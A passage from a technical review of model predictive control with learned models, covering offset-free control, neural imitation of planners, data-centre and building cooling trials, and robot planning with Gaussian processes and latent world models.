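> x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.6(1 + θ)x(k−1),

which converges only if the pump is less than 5/3 times as strong as modelled. The delay halves the tolerated strength.

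Delay compensation recovers part of this. While the optimiser runs, the plant is carrying out a known action, so the controller can use the model to predict the state when the new action will take effect, and plan from there. With an exact model, the tank then converges as fast as without delay, apart from the first step. The tolerated strength rises to 8/3, still less than 10/3 because the prediction contains model error. A robust controller must also tighten its constraints to allow for this error. In the tank with a limit at 0 and errors of up to 0.2, one step of delay requires the controller to plan to stay another 0.2 away from the limit.

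### Networks that imitate the planner

Engineers can avoid most of the computation at run time by solving the planning problem in advance for many states and training a neural network to reproduce the first action. Evaluating the network takes a fraction of a millisecond, but its actions differ slightly from the planner's. Alsmeier and colleagues treat this difference as a disturbance. If the network's action is always within ε of the planner's, and the plant's next state changes by at most L_u times a change in the action, the network adds an error of at most L_u ε to the next state. They design a robust MPC that tolerates this error and then train the network to meet the ε bound.

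To certify ε between the training points, they use the same argument as the Lipschitz bound for learned models. If the network is within ε_D of the planner's action κ(x_i) at every training state x_i, then

> |κ(x) − κ_NN(x)| ≤ ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)|x − x_i|,

where κ_NN is the network and L_MPC and L_NN are the Lipschitz constants of the planner and the network. Every state must therefore lie within (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN) of a training point.

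In a simulated reactor whose state consisted of four concentrations, ε was 0.05, or 10 percent of the action range, and ε_D was 0.01. With these values, the nearest training point could be at most 0.006 away, which required solving 6.4 million problems. Halving this distance would require about 16 times as many. The network reduced the average computing time from 20.7 to 0.59 milliseconds. In 100 runs of 160 steps, it broke no limit, and its largest error was 0.0009. For the drone, whose controller had sometimes missed its deadline, the network never took more than 2 milliseconds.

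The certificate has two weak points. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced L_NN during training, but they estimated L_MPC from slopes at 10,000 sampled states, and the planner's actions may change faster between those states. The actions can also jump, for example when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. The theorem then requires a training point on the same side of the jump, which dense sampling alone doesn't ensure.

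The design also tolerates only small model errors. In the reactor, the tightening allows for a state error of 0.0025 from the network and only 0.001 from all other sources. A plant whose model comes from data would usually need a larger allowance, and the tube widens quickly because this MPC plans without corrections. For the drone, the tightening removed 31 percent of the permitted height range and 37 percent of the permitted speed range by the end of a 30-step horizon.

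In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a statistical certificate instead. They train the network on 6 million solved problems, run it from random starting states and count the runs in which its error never exceeds a prescribed bound. On a two-state benchmark, the error stayed within the bound in 90.95 percent of 100,000 runs, so the true share is at least 90.5 percent with 99.999 percent confidence. For runs that stay within the bound, the theory guarantees that the plant meets its limits and converges.

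The limits held far more often than that. In a further 500,000 runs, Yu and colleagues saw no violations, and every run converged. For starting states drawn in the same way, this puts the probability of a violation below 0.0006 percent with 95 percent confidence. Exceeding the error bound is therefore usually harmless. Both figures apply only to the simulated plant, which matched the planner's model exactly. They are also averages over starting states, so they are weak evidence about a rare state in which the network is wrong.

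Alsmeier and colleagues also mention a method that checks the network's proposals during operation and uses a fallback if they fail. If the network outputs a whole plan, the controller can simulate it with the cautious model and carry it out only if it meets the tightened limits and ends in the terminal set. This check requires no optimisation, and safety no longer depends on a bound on the network's error.

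## Industrial process and building control

Factories and buildings suit replanning because they change slowly. A distillation column or a chiller plant takes minutes to hours to respond, so the optimiser has time to finish, and the next measurement usually arrives before a wrong first step does much damage. Sensors cover most of the important temperatures, pressures and flows, and engineers know which values are safe. Process engineers also have decades of experience with MPC.

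### What an industrial controller usually contains

In a refinery or chemical plant, MPC usually adjusts the setpoints of many simple feedback controllers, often about once a minute. Each controller holds one flow, pressure or temperature at its setpoint. Separate interlocks shut equipment down when a measurement crosses a trip limit. They usually have their own sensors and hardware, and they do not use the MPC's model.

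Engineers typically obtain the model from step tests. They change one setpoint slightly, record how every output responds until it settles, and repeat this for the next setpoint. This produces a linear model that is accurate near normal operating conditions. Limits on valves and setpoints are hard, while limits on outputs such as temperatures are usually soft and often ranked by which the controller relaxes first.

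Such a controller often lacks the terminal set that the proofs require, and relies instead on a horizon long enough for a stable plant to settle. It usually also lacks a proven bound on the model error, so no theorem guarantees that the outputs stay within their limits. At best it has inherent robustness of unknown size. In practice, engineers tighten the constraints from experience, keeping the setpoint away from the limit by a margin based on how much the output has varied in the past. If the margin is too small, the interlock protects the plant regardless of what the planner does.

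### Removing a lasting error

A steady leak of 0.1 per period holds the storage tank 0.17 below its set height, however long nominal MPC runs. Industrial controllers commonly remove such errors with offset-free MPC, which estimates a constant disturbance d and plans with it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control*, give the standard linear form:

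> x⁺ = Ax + Bu + B_d d
>
> d⁺ = d
>
> y = Cx + C_d d

Here y contains the measured outputs, and the matrices B_d and C_d determine where the disturbance enters. The controller repeats three operations.

1. It compares the measured output with the prediction and uses the difference to correct its estimates of the state and of d.
2. It calculates the resting state and resting action that would hold the output at its setpoint if the estimate d̂ were correct.
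3. It solves the usual planning problem with d̂ in the model, and measures costs from the new resting point.

The tank model is x⁺ = x + u + d, and the resting action is −d̂. The control law changes from u = −0.6x to u = −d̂ − 0.6x. Suppose the controller adds half of every prediction error to d̂, and the leak starts while the level is at 0.

| Periods since the leak began | Level without the estimate | Level with the estimate | Estimate d̂ |
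|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| 2 | −0.140 | −0.090 | −0.075 |
| 3 | −0.156 | −0.061 | −0.088 |
| 5 | −0.165 | −0.021 | −0.097 |
| 10 | −0.167 | −0.001 | −0.100 |

If the loop settles, the lasting error disappears. The estimate d̂ has stopped changing, so the predicted level must equal the measured level. Because the level is also constant, u must equal −d̂. The control law sets u = −d̂ − 0.6x, so x must be 0.

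This argument holds whatever caused the error. If the pump is also worn and delivers only 80 percent of each order, the controller has to order 0.125 to balance the leak, and d̂ settles at −0.125. This value overstates the leak but is the correction the model needs at this level.

The argument depends on the loop settling, which the estimator can make harder. With the estimator above, the tank converges only if the pump is less than about 2.1 times as strong as modelled, compared with 10/3 times without it. The setpoint and disturbance must also become constant. If the leak keeps growing, the estimate lags behind it and an error remains.

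The measurements can determine at most as many disturbances as there are measured outputs. If the two numbers are equal, a stable estimator can settle only when every output prediction is correct. Son and colleagues also require that no limit is active once the plant has settled. For example, a leak of 1.2 is more than the tank's pump can balance, so no estimate will restore the level.

Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden (2026), in *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control*, extend offset-free control to controllers that predict directly from recorded sequences of inputs and outputs, without fitting a separate model. They point out that a controller needs a disturbance model to remove lasting errors, and that, contrary to a common misconception, optimising changes in the action instead of the action itself is not enough. In their simulations, a version that explicitly estimates a disturbance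 on each output performed about as well as the established alternative and had a smaller optimisation problem.

However, their version excludes plants like the tank, whose level stays wherever the pump leaves it. If the reading is 0.1 lower than expected, the tank may contain less water or the disturbance may have shifted the reading, and the data would look the same either way. The tank's disturbance therefore has to enter through the flow, as in the example.

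The method also works with models of nonlinear plants. *Handling plant-model mismatch in Koopman Lyapunov-based model predictive control* (2020) adds it to a Koopman model, a linear model in transformed coordinates, and tests it on a simulated reactor. With a nonlinear plant, the right correction depends on the operating point, so the controller has to find it again after each setpoint change. Son and colleagues train a small neural network on past corrections to map each setpoint to the correction it needed. The controller starts from that value, and the ordinary estimator corrects the remaining error. This improved tracking in their simulations.

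Offset-free MPC addresses the error that remains after the plant has settled, but it does not keep the plant within its limits before then. In the table, the level drops by 0.1 before the controller has any evidence of a leak.

### Energy savings in the field

Data centre cooling is the best-known test of learned models in this sector. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a system that recommended cooling settings. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (2018), Gasparik, Gamble and Gao describe a later version that controls the cooling directly.

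The same year, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reported a test on one of Google's server floors. Dozens of air handling units cooled the floor, each with a fan and a water valve. The researchers fitted a linear model that predicted temperatures and air pressures from the last five measurements, and the controller replanned every 30 seconds. They ran the controller for one day with the same kind of setpoints as the old controllers and compared it with a week of normal operation. Costs were 6 percent lower. When the controller directly regulated the air temperature in front of the servers, which the old controllers could not do, costs were about 9 percent lower.

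These figures come from short tests. The comparison includes only times and units with temperatures and pressures near their targets, which made up about three quarters of the data for the test with equal setpoints. The old controllers had lower costs, by the controller's own cost measure, when the supply water was cold and the server load was low. Lazic and colleagues say longer experiments are needed to measure the savings precisely.

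Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a stronger design in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a learned controller for three months at each of two sites, a university and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Control alternated daily between the learned controller and rules that Trane, the equipment maker, had programmed. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other site.

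Every five minutes, the controller uses ten neural networks to predict energy use and 24 sensor readings over the next 15 minutes for up to 100,000 combinations of settings. It discards combinations that it expects to break a limit, and usually carries out the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. It does not plan a sequence of actions. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment runs near full capacity and the controller has little choice of settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

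*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested two controllers for about a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both adjusted a heat pump's thermostat and made a new 24-hour plan every hour. One used MPC with a fixed model. The other used model-based reinforcement learning and updated its model and cost weights every day.

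In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on recorded operating data and tested it in a working data centre.

| Trial | Comparison | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | One day per learned controller, one week of the old ones | 6 to 9 percent of server-floor cooling cost |
| Luo and colleagues | Three months per site, alternating daily | 9 and 13 percent of chiller plant energy |
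| Mulayim and colleagues | 23 usable days per controller, 65 days of constant setpoints | 18 percent (MPC) and 21 percent (reinforcement learning) of heat pump energy |
| Zhan and colleagues | 2,000 hours of experiments in total | 14 to 21 percent of cooling energy |

The savings measured in the house depend on whether one corrects for indoor temperature. Their 95 percent confidence intervals run from 4 to 31 percent for MPC and from 3 to 38 percent for reinforcement learning, so the trial does not show which saves more. The house was also colder under both controllers, averaging 19.1 °C with MPC and 18.3 °C with reinforcement learning, compared with 19.9 °C with constant setpoints and 19.5 °C for the occupants' preferred schedule. After correcting for indoor temperature, Mulayim and colleagues found savings of 11 percent for MPC and 8 percent for reinforcement learning. The occupants reported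 discomfort three times under reinforcement learning.

Heat from neighbouring rooms can also distort results. If a trial lowers the temperature on one floor in winter, heat flows in from the floors above and below, which then need more heating. A meter on the test floor records the saving there but not the extra heating on the other floors. *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (2026) raises this problem for trials that control only part of a building.

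The chemical company Evonik (2026) reports in *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* that AI helps its Oxeno business save energy and reduce emissions. Because this is a company magazine's account of its own plants, it is weaker evidence than a trial that switches controllers every day.

### Data from a controller that never explored

Most plants have years of operating records, but these can be nearly useless for learning what the actions do. Suppose the tank has always run under the rule u = −0.6x. Every recorded step then satisfies x⁺ = 0.4x. A model of the form x⁺ = ax + bu fits these data perfectly whenever

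> a − 0.6b = 0.4.

The true values a = 1 and b = 1 satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.4 and b = 0, which describe a tank that returns to its target by itself and a pump that does nothing. The values a = −0.2 and b = −1 also fit, although they describe a pump that works in reverse. More data from the same rule cannot distinguish these models. A planner that uses the model with b = 0 leaves the pump off, so the real level stays where it is.

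Schoellig and colleagues list a rank condition on the data among the requirements for controllers that predict directly from recorded sequences. The tank's records fail this condition because the action is always the same multiple of the level. Adding small random changes to the action would fix this, since the level would then respond to something other than its own past.

Luo and colleagues had this problem. Trane's rules were deterministic and many settings had hardly changed in the records, so the neural networks learned to predict energy use from the sensor readings alone and ignored the actions. Their prediction error on the records was low, but a controller cannot use such a model to choose between actions because its predictions are the same for each one.

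The team found the fault by changing one action at a time in the model's input and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. At low load, for example, running two chillers should take more energy than running one. They collected a few dozen such relationships and made agreement with them the main criterion for deploying a new model, even when the ordinary prediction error got worse. They also reduced the number of inputs and trained only on data from the learned controller, which tried a promising but uncertain action 5 percent of the time. They discarded the data from the old rules, although there was about ten times as much of it.

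To measure the value of exploration, Lazic and colleagues randomly varied every fan speed and valve position within a safe range for three hours. They then compared the model learned from this data with two others, using each for about a day.

| Training data | Average control cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110 |
| One week of the old controllers | 118 |
| Three hours of a controller that always took the action it thought best | 140 |

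The costs cover only times when temperature and pressure were near their targets. The ranking was the same at every combination of water temperature and server load that the researchers compared. The controller trained on the old records also missed its targets most often, despite having 56 times as much data.

*Very Exciting* (2026) also finds, across 32 buildings, that a model with low prediction error under the old controller is not necessarily the best one for planning. A network trained on ordinary operation predicted ordinary operation to within 0.08 °C on average, but it did not give MPC the lowest cost in any building. The lowest cost came from a different network in 25 buildings, one trained on data in which the inputs were deliberately ramped up and down, and from a linear model refitted online in the other seven.

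To start safely in the house, Mulayim and colleagues first trained the reinforcement learning controller to imitate the existing one. This limited exploration because deliberate temperature changes would have spoiled the examples, so the training data contained mostly constant setpoints. The MPC model had better data because the occupants had lowered the thermostat at night. Some training settings for the learning controller gave smaller temperature errors but appeared to underestimate the effect of the heating considerably, so the researchers chose a model with a larger error.

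### Faulty sensors and changing equipment

An error bound describes the plant at the time of the measurements. In the chiller plants, mineral deposits, dirt and corrosion reduced performance over months to years, and cleaning restored it at once. Sensor readings drifted, then jumped back when someone recalibrated the sensors. Engineers also changed the software that passed the controller's settings to the equipment. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks daily, which helps with slow changes. But on the day after a cleaning, almost all the training data come from before it, when the plant performed worse.

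Such changes can also invalidate the guarantees of methods with stronger proofs. In set-membership estimation, combining data from before and after the change may rule out the true model, leaving the controller with a tighter but incorrect uncertainty bound.

Some learned corrections are safe only if a particular sensor is accurate. In one of the chiller plants, the water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). A chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the pipe, so the learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F to make the pipe's sensor read 45 °F. This saves energy and respects the limit if the pipe's sensor is accurate, but if the chiller's sensor is the accurate one, the water is 2 °F too warm.

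Offset-free MPC is also vulnerable to sensor bias because it drives the measured value to the setpoint. If the tank's sensor reads 0.1 too high, the real level ends up 0.1 too low. No disturbance estimate can reveal this error without a second source of information. Lazic and colleagues used the median of several nearby sensors, which protects against one faulty sensor but not against an error the sensors share.

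In the house, the models used the temperature in the return air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often reached its setpoint first and switched the heating off early, so the heat pump used less power than planned. The learning controller treated the resulting temperatures as consequences of its planned actions. Over the month, its estimate of the effect of sunlight became negative, as if the sun cooled the house. No sensor measured the temperature of the walls and furniture, which store heat. Both models treated this temperature as constant within each plan, although it slowly changes.

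Communication failures were a further problem because the log can record a command as carried out when the thermostat never received it. With a fixed model, the only effect is a temporary loss of control, but a model that learns from the log also learns a false relationship. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using a step for training. Failures of the data connection or the measuring system interrupted the learning controller five times, and about seven days were lost.

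### What kept the plants within their limits

In the trials by Lazic, Luo and Mulayim, the developers controlled the risk without relying on a proven bound on the model error or an invariant terminal set.

On Google's server floor, the controller had hard limits only on fan speeds, valve positions and how fast these could change. The ranges came from past operation. Temperature and pressure appeared only as targets in the objective, so the optimisation problem did not rule out high temperatures, even though it kept fan speeds within their usual range.

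Luo and colleagues imposed 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. They guaranteed the limits on actions by discarding every setting that broke one. They considered a guarantee impossible for the limits on sensor readings, since it would depend on the networks' predictions. The learned controller met these limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did.

The building management system checked each setting the learned controller chose and could change it before it reached the equipment. An operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could take over, and either Trane or the research team could end its control at any time. Control returned automatically to the old rules if a violation exceeded the tolerated size or if the learned controller found no permitted action. Trane then had to flip the switch again to restore learned control.

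Facility managers had never had to write down all their limits before, and some combinations left the controller no permitted action. The researchers worked with Trane to relax the conflicting limits. Recursive feasibility would have ruled out this situation in advance, but here it was harmless because a second controller could always take over.

Luo and colleagues also used fixed, hand-written rules instead of planning to decide how many chillers to run. A chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once in two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A controller with this horizon might switch off a chiller that it would need half an hour later. A suitable terminal set could prevent this without fixed rules.

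The house had a simpler safeguard, a separate software layer that rejected every setpoint below 17 °C. Even a controller that picked setpoints at random could not have applied a lower one. The safety record in the house and in the chiller plants is therefore weak evidence about the learned models. It does show that engineers can test an unproven planner at low risk if the range of commands is narrow and the old controller is ready to take over.

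Comfort limits can be weaker than equipment limits. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) describes a controller that lets occupants set a budget for the average comfort violation in kelvin-hours. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour. The model predictive controller completed three six-day runs in an occupied home in 2026. With budgets of 0.015 and 0.030 kelvin-hours per step, the average violation ended close to the budget.

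Zhan and colleagues report no violations of safety or operating limits in their 2,000 hours. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, this record rules out only rates above about one every four weeks, with 95 percent confidence. The record also covers the whole installation, including any checks between the learned controller and the equipment, so it does not show what the controller would have done alone.

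*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling based on a simulation of the Frontier supercomputer, proposes a more cautious route to deployment. Developers first train the controller and its safety layer in simulation, then test the controller with real hardware. The controller next runs in "shadow mode" in a working data centre, where it receives live measurements but its decisions are only logged. Operators can compare these decisions with those of the existing system without risk, but they cannot see how the plant would have responded to them, because the existing system is still in control. A model that predicts no effect from the controller's actions, or the opposite of the true effect for one of them, can therefore pass through this stage unnoticed unless the resulting decisions look strange enough for an operator to question them.

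## Robots that plan with learned models

The controller of a chiller plant has minutes to correct a bad step, but the controller of a racing car or a quadrotor has a few hundredths of a second, and a robot arm that tips over a bottle cannot undo the mistake. Some robots use a physical model, with positions in metres and speeds in metres per second, and learn only the model's error. Others plan in the latent states of a large world model trained on video. A corrected physical model comes close to meeting the assumptions of the proofs, but it describes only one machine, and sensors must be able to measure that machine's state. A latent world model lets a robot handle unfamiliar objects using camera images, but its developers cannot prove that the robot stays within its limits.

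### Learning the error of a physical model

In Gaussian process MPC, the plant follows

> x⁺ = f(x, u) + B g(x, u) + w,

where f is the physical model, g is the part it misses, B determines which states g affects, and w is noise. For a race car, f describes the body and tyres, and a Gaussian process learns g from the differences between predicted and measured motion. Bartels, Lahr and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control*, predict the mean path μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread around it:

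> Σ⁺ = AΣAᵀ + BΣ_gBᵀ + Σ_w.

Here A is the slope of the corrected model with respect to the state, Σ_g is the Gaussian process's uncertainty and Σ_w is the noise. If the track limit is h(x) ≤ 0 and C is the slope of h, the plan must satisfy

> h(μ) + α√(CΣCᵀ) ≤ 0.

The factor α is 1.64 for a 95 percent probability of meeting the limit and 2.33 for 99 percent. With a sideways standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the car plans to stay 4.9 centimetres inside the edge for 95 percent and 7.0 centimetres for 99 percent.

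This margin resembles the tightening in tube MPC, but it relies on approximations. The positions would follow a normal distribution only if the dynamics were linear, and the probability applies to each step and each limit separately. The formula also adds the Gaussian process's uncertainty at every step as if its errors were independent, but g is one fixed function, and its estimate can be wrong in the same direction all the way round a bend. If errors add up, 25 independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre each give a total with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, compared with 25 millimetres if the errors are identical. The optimisation also has no terminal set, so nothing ensures that a plan will exist at the next step.

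Dubied and colleagues write that controllers of this type had succeeded in experiments but mostly lacked guarantees that they would stay within their limits. They proved such a guarantee for their own controller and demonstrated the controller in simulation, so the hardware results below come from controllers without a proof.

*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) reports an early test on a miniature race car. The car first drove with a poorly tuned physical model. A Gaussian process trained on 325 data points then shortened the average lap by 0.71 seconds, or almost 7 percent. In the simulations of *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (2017), the car severely violated the track limits with the uncorrected model once the researchers added noise. A reference controller drove slightly faster than the Gaussian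 process controllers but violated the limits more. In the racing simulation of *L4acados* (2024), the controller violated soft limits a few times even with the exact model, because the solver ran only one iteration per step and the simulator had delays.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MAP2*, tested a newer design on a one-tenth-scale car. An MPC with a simple geometric model of the car's motion determines the sideways acceleration. A table calculated from a tyre model converts this into a steering angle, and a Gaussian process corrects the angle for the difference between the table and the real car. Compared with two controllers that steer towards a point further along the track, the design reduced the average sideways error by 38 and 45 percent and the average lap time by at least 1.5 percent.

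Huang and colleagues apply the correction after the optimisation, so the plan's limits don't account for the Gaussian process or its uncertainty. The track limits are also soft, with a quadratic penalty, so the plan may include small, avoidable violations.

Two other studies used the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. Badakis, Lazar and Tóth (2026), in *Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation*, calculate how the mean and the uncertainty change along the plan, which makes the controller less cautious than earlier ones. They rewrite the problem exactly as a series of quadratic programmes that can be solved quickly. The controller in *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) replanned 50 times per second with Gaussian processes trained only in simulation. The quadrotor stayed within its constraint in the hardware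 test, where a motion capture system measured its state. Such tests show that the margins can work on a real machine, but a few flights cannot establish a 99 percent probability of meeting the constraint.

### Planning in the code of a video model

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, without any information about actions. The network learned to predict an encoded representation of the hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. The researchers then trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, to predict how a robot's movements change this representation. The resulting world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, needed less than 62 hours of video of a Franka arm, a common research robot, and the video included failed attempts.

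The robot receives an image of the goal. At each step, it uses the cross-entropy method to search for the gripper movement whose predicted code is closest to the goal image's code. The search runs for ten rounds, with 800 samples in each. The robot replans after every movement, and planning each one took 16 seconds on a single graphics card. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones are rare in the training data.

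They tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, without collecting any data there. Each success rate below comes from ten trials.

| Task | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 90% | 60% |
| Move a box while holding it | 80% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 80% |
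| Pick up and place a box | 80% | 50% |

Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded movements, also reached every position but placed the cup in only 15 percent of trials and the box in 10 percent. The rates are rough because there were so few trials; eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 44 and 97 percent.

Replanning compensates for some of the model's errors. In one reaching task, the model gave the best rating to a movement about half as long as the correct one. With a single plan, the arm would have stopped halfway, but by replanning from a new image after each movement, it came within 4 centimetres of its goal in all three reaching examples. The model also has to infer the directions of movement from the image, often without seeing the robot's base. The researchers therefore tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well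 in all the experiments.

The robot needed two intermediate images as well as the final one to pick up and place an object, and it switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Planning the 18 steps took almost five minutes. With Cosmos, a world model that generates video, planning one movement took four minutes, and the robot never placed an object successfully.

### Longer tasks, faster control and rescued policies

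Without intermediate images, the planner fails because the arm must first move away from the final position to fetch the object. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second world model that predicts further ahead in one jump. A planner uses it to find a sequence of intermediate latent states that leads to the goal. A second planner then looks for movements that reach the first of these states, and both plan again after every step. More than about 1.5 seconds ahead, the single jump was more accurate than many short steps of the ordinary model, but the ordinary model was more accurate below one second.

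With only the final image, success rose from 0 to 70 percent for placing a cup, from 0 to 60 percent for a box, and from 30 to 70 percent for opening and closing drawers. Each object's result comes from 50 trials, but these cover only ten combinations of start and goal. Repeats of the same combination usually ended the same way, so the evidence is weaker than 50 independent trials would provide. Most remaining failures were near misses or came from misjudging depth in the image.

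Planning speed depends mostly on the size of the model. In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) control a 1.3-kilogram quadrotor with a latent model of only about 9,000 parameters, which receives the estimated state instead of camera images. The onboard computer can evaluate 512 action sequences in about 10 milliseconds. They trained the model entirely in simulation, on 20,000 flights with randomly varied mass, motors and air resistance.

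The controller needs positions and speeds to calculate its tracking cost, and Rao and colleagues point out that it would also need them to enforce limits. They therefore train another network to turn each latent state into corrections to standard equations of motion, which then give the position, speed and orientation. The average error in predicted position was 1.43 metres with this method, compared with 5.56 metres for a network that learned the whole conversion.

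In outdoor flights, the tracking error averaged 0.24 metres on a circle at up to 2.45 metres per second and 0.45 metres on a figure-eight course at up to 7.2 metres per second. A model that predicted the state directly gave errors of 0.39 and 0.61 metres. The controller limited the motor forces, but its objective contained no obstacles or position limits, so the flights don't test whether it would satisfy such constraints.

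Planning can also help a robot recover when it normally acts without planning. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed policy that turns camera images directly into movements. A separate network estimates how close the policy is to completing its task. When progress stalls, a planner uses a world model to search for a short correction, then returns control to the policy.

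A Franka arm's success rate at opening a lunchbox with a cloth lid rose from 40 percent (120 trials) to 60 percent (50 trials). The 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 36 percentage points. One planning cycle took 108 milliseconds. The monitor intervened in all 20 failed trials, so the failures came from the corrections rather than from missed warnings.

In 3,000 simulated comparisons, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 percent. It prevented 369 failures but caused 102 new ones. In one task, the world model predicted that the robot would grasp a thin bottle in cases where it did not do so in the simulator, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

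Crosby and colleagues also tried a fallback that works more like a safety filter, keeping the robot in states from which it can still reach the goal. On four tasks, this lowered the success rate from 65.2 to 59.2 percent. They explain that staying in these states gives little guidance once the robot has lost progress.

### Why the proofs do not transfer to latent world models

Tube MPC needs a bound on the model error in the same units as the limits. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each image as 360,448 numbers, and a given difference between two of these codes does not correspond to a fixed distance in centimetres. For example, two positions of a cup may have almost the same code if the gripper hides the cup.

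A limit such as "stay 5 centimetres away from the glass" therefore has no formula in the code. Developers must train another network D to translate latent states into physical quantities. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, trains one to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the predicted code is within ε_z of the true code, D has Lipschitz constant L_D, and D is within ε_D of the true distance on the codes of real observations, then

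> |true distance − predicted distance| ≤ ε_D + L_D ε_z.

For example, ε_z = 0.02, L_D = 1.5 and ε_D = 0.05 metres give a margin of 0.08 metres. Younger limits L_D during training, but nobody has proved values for ε_z and ε_D that hold at every state and action. The average error on test data cannot replace them because the planner may select an adversarial plan.

The proofs also need the true state or a bound on the measurement error, but a camera image may not show an object's depth or how slippery its surface is.

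The terminal set is also missing. Engineers can use joint angles to describe a state that may be safe, such as an arm standing still above an empty table. But many real situations can share a latent code, and nobody can check that one action keeps all of them within their limits. The planner in V-JEPA 2-AC uses no terminal set and only compares the predicted final state with the goal. Younger's planner ends each plan with a learned estimate of the future return, but nobody has shown that this estimate meets the condition that a stability proof requires of a terminal cost.

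Contact causes a problem even for models in physical units. Suppose a gripper that closes 4 millimetres off centre lifts a cup by 20 centimetres, while one that closes 5 millimetres off centre misses it. A 1-millimetre difference in the gripper's position then changes the cup's height by 200 millimetres, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 200 and a tube based on it would be too wide to be useful. Allan and colleagues' theorem on inherent robustness does not cover such a jump either, because it assumes a continuous model.

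Forcing the model to be smooth makes planning easier, but the real outcome still jumps. If the model's Lipschitz constant in these units is 1.5, its predictions for the two gripper positions differ by at most 1.5 millimetres, so at least one prediction must be wrong by more than 99 millimetres. Crosby and colleagues use a learned estimate of progress partly because, with camera images and contact, it is intractable to calculate exactly which states can reach the goal.

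A safety filter with a physical model can still keep a robot arm's joints and speeds within their limits, but it cannot stop the arm from tipping over a bottle missing from its model.

### How often a planner breaks limits in practice

Younger measured how often planners without such a proof break limits. In two simulated tasks, a small robot must drive to a series of goals without touching obstacles. The simpler task, PointGoal1, has eight danger zones, and PointGoal2 has ten danger zones and ten vases. The world models learned only from recorded trajectories. An episode ends at the first violation or after 1,000 steps.

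Let h(z) be the predicted distance to the nearest violation minus a safety margin ε. Every step of the plan must satisfy

> h(next state) ≥ 0.95 h(present state),

so the robot may use up at most 5 percent of its remaining distance per step. The planner starts from a sampled plan, replaces the neural networks with straight-line approximations around it, solves the resulting quadratic programme and repeats. It can then report that it has found a plan that meets the limits in the model, that no such plan exists nearby, or that the search did not converge.

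In PointGoal1, with a horizon of ten steps, the share of episodes ending in a violation fell steadily as the margin grew, from 57 percent with no margin to 7 percent at 0.5 metres. The average return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 metres, so the safer robot reached fewer goals. Each rate comes from 30 episodes, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 7 percent rate is about 2 to 21 percent.

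In PointGoal2, violations fell from 37 percent without a margin to 13 percent with margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, but rose to 43 percent with a margin of 0.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the forbidden circles around the 20 obstacles have a combined area of about 36 square metres, counting overlaps twice, in a region of only 16 square metres. The share of steps at which the planner reported no feasible plan nearby rose from 0 to 26 percent. At those steps, it carried out a plan that broke the limit in the model, because the study had no fallback.

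In PointGoal1, every planner was safer with horizons of 20 and 30 steps than with ten. However, each horizon had its own world model, and the models for longer horizons were trained on longer sequences, so the improvement may come from the model. The longer plans also took 2.2 to 3.6 seconds per step, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 seconds for ten-step plans.

With margins of at least 0.1 metres, about two thirds of the violations occurred in the first 300 steps, and 93 to 98 percent followed a plan that the model had already predicted would fail the safety condition. When a plan failed the condition, a violation followed within ten steps about one time in 30, compared with about one time in 2,000 when the plan passed. In 720 episodes, the main planner had 12 violations without a warning. A perfect fallback would have prevented the others, though those episodes could still have ended in a violation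 later.

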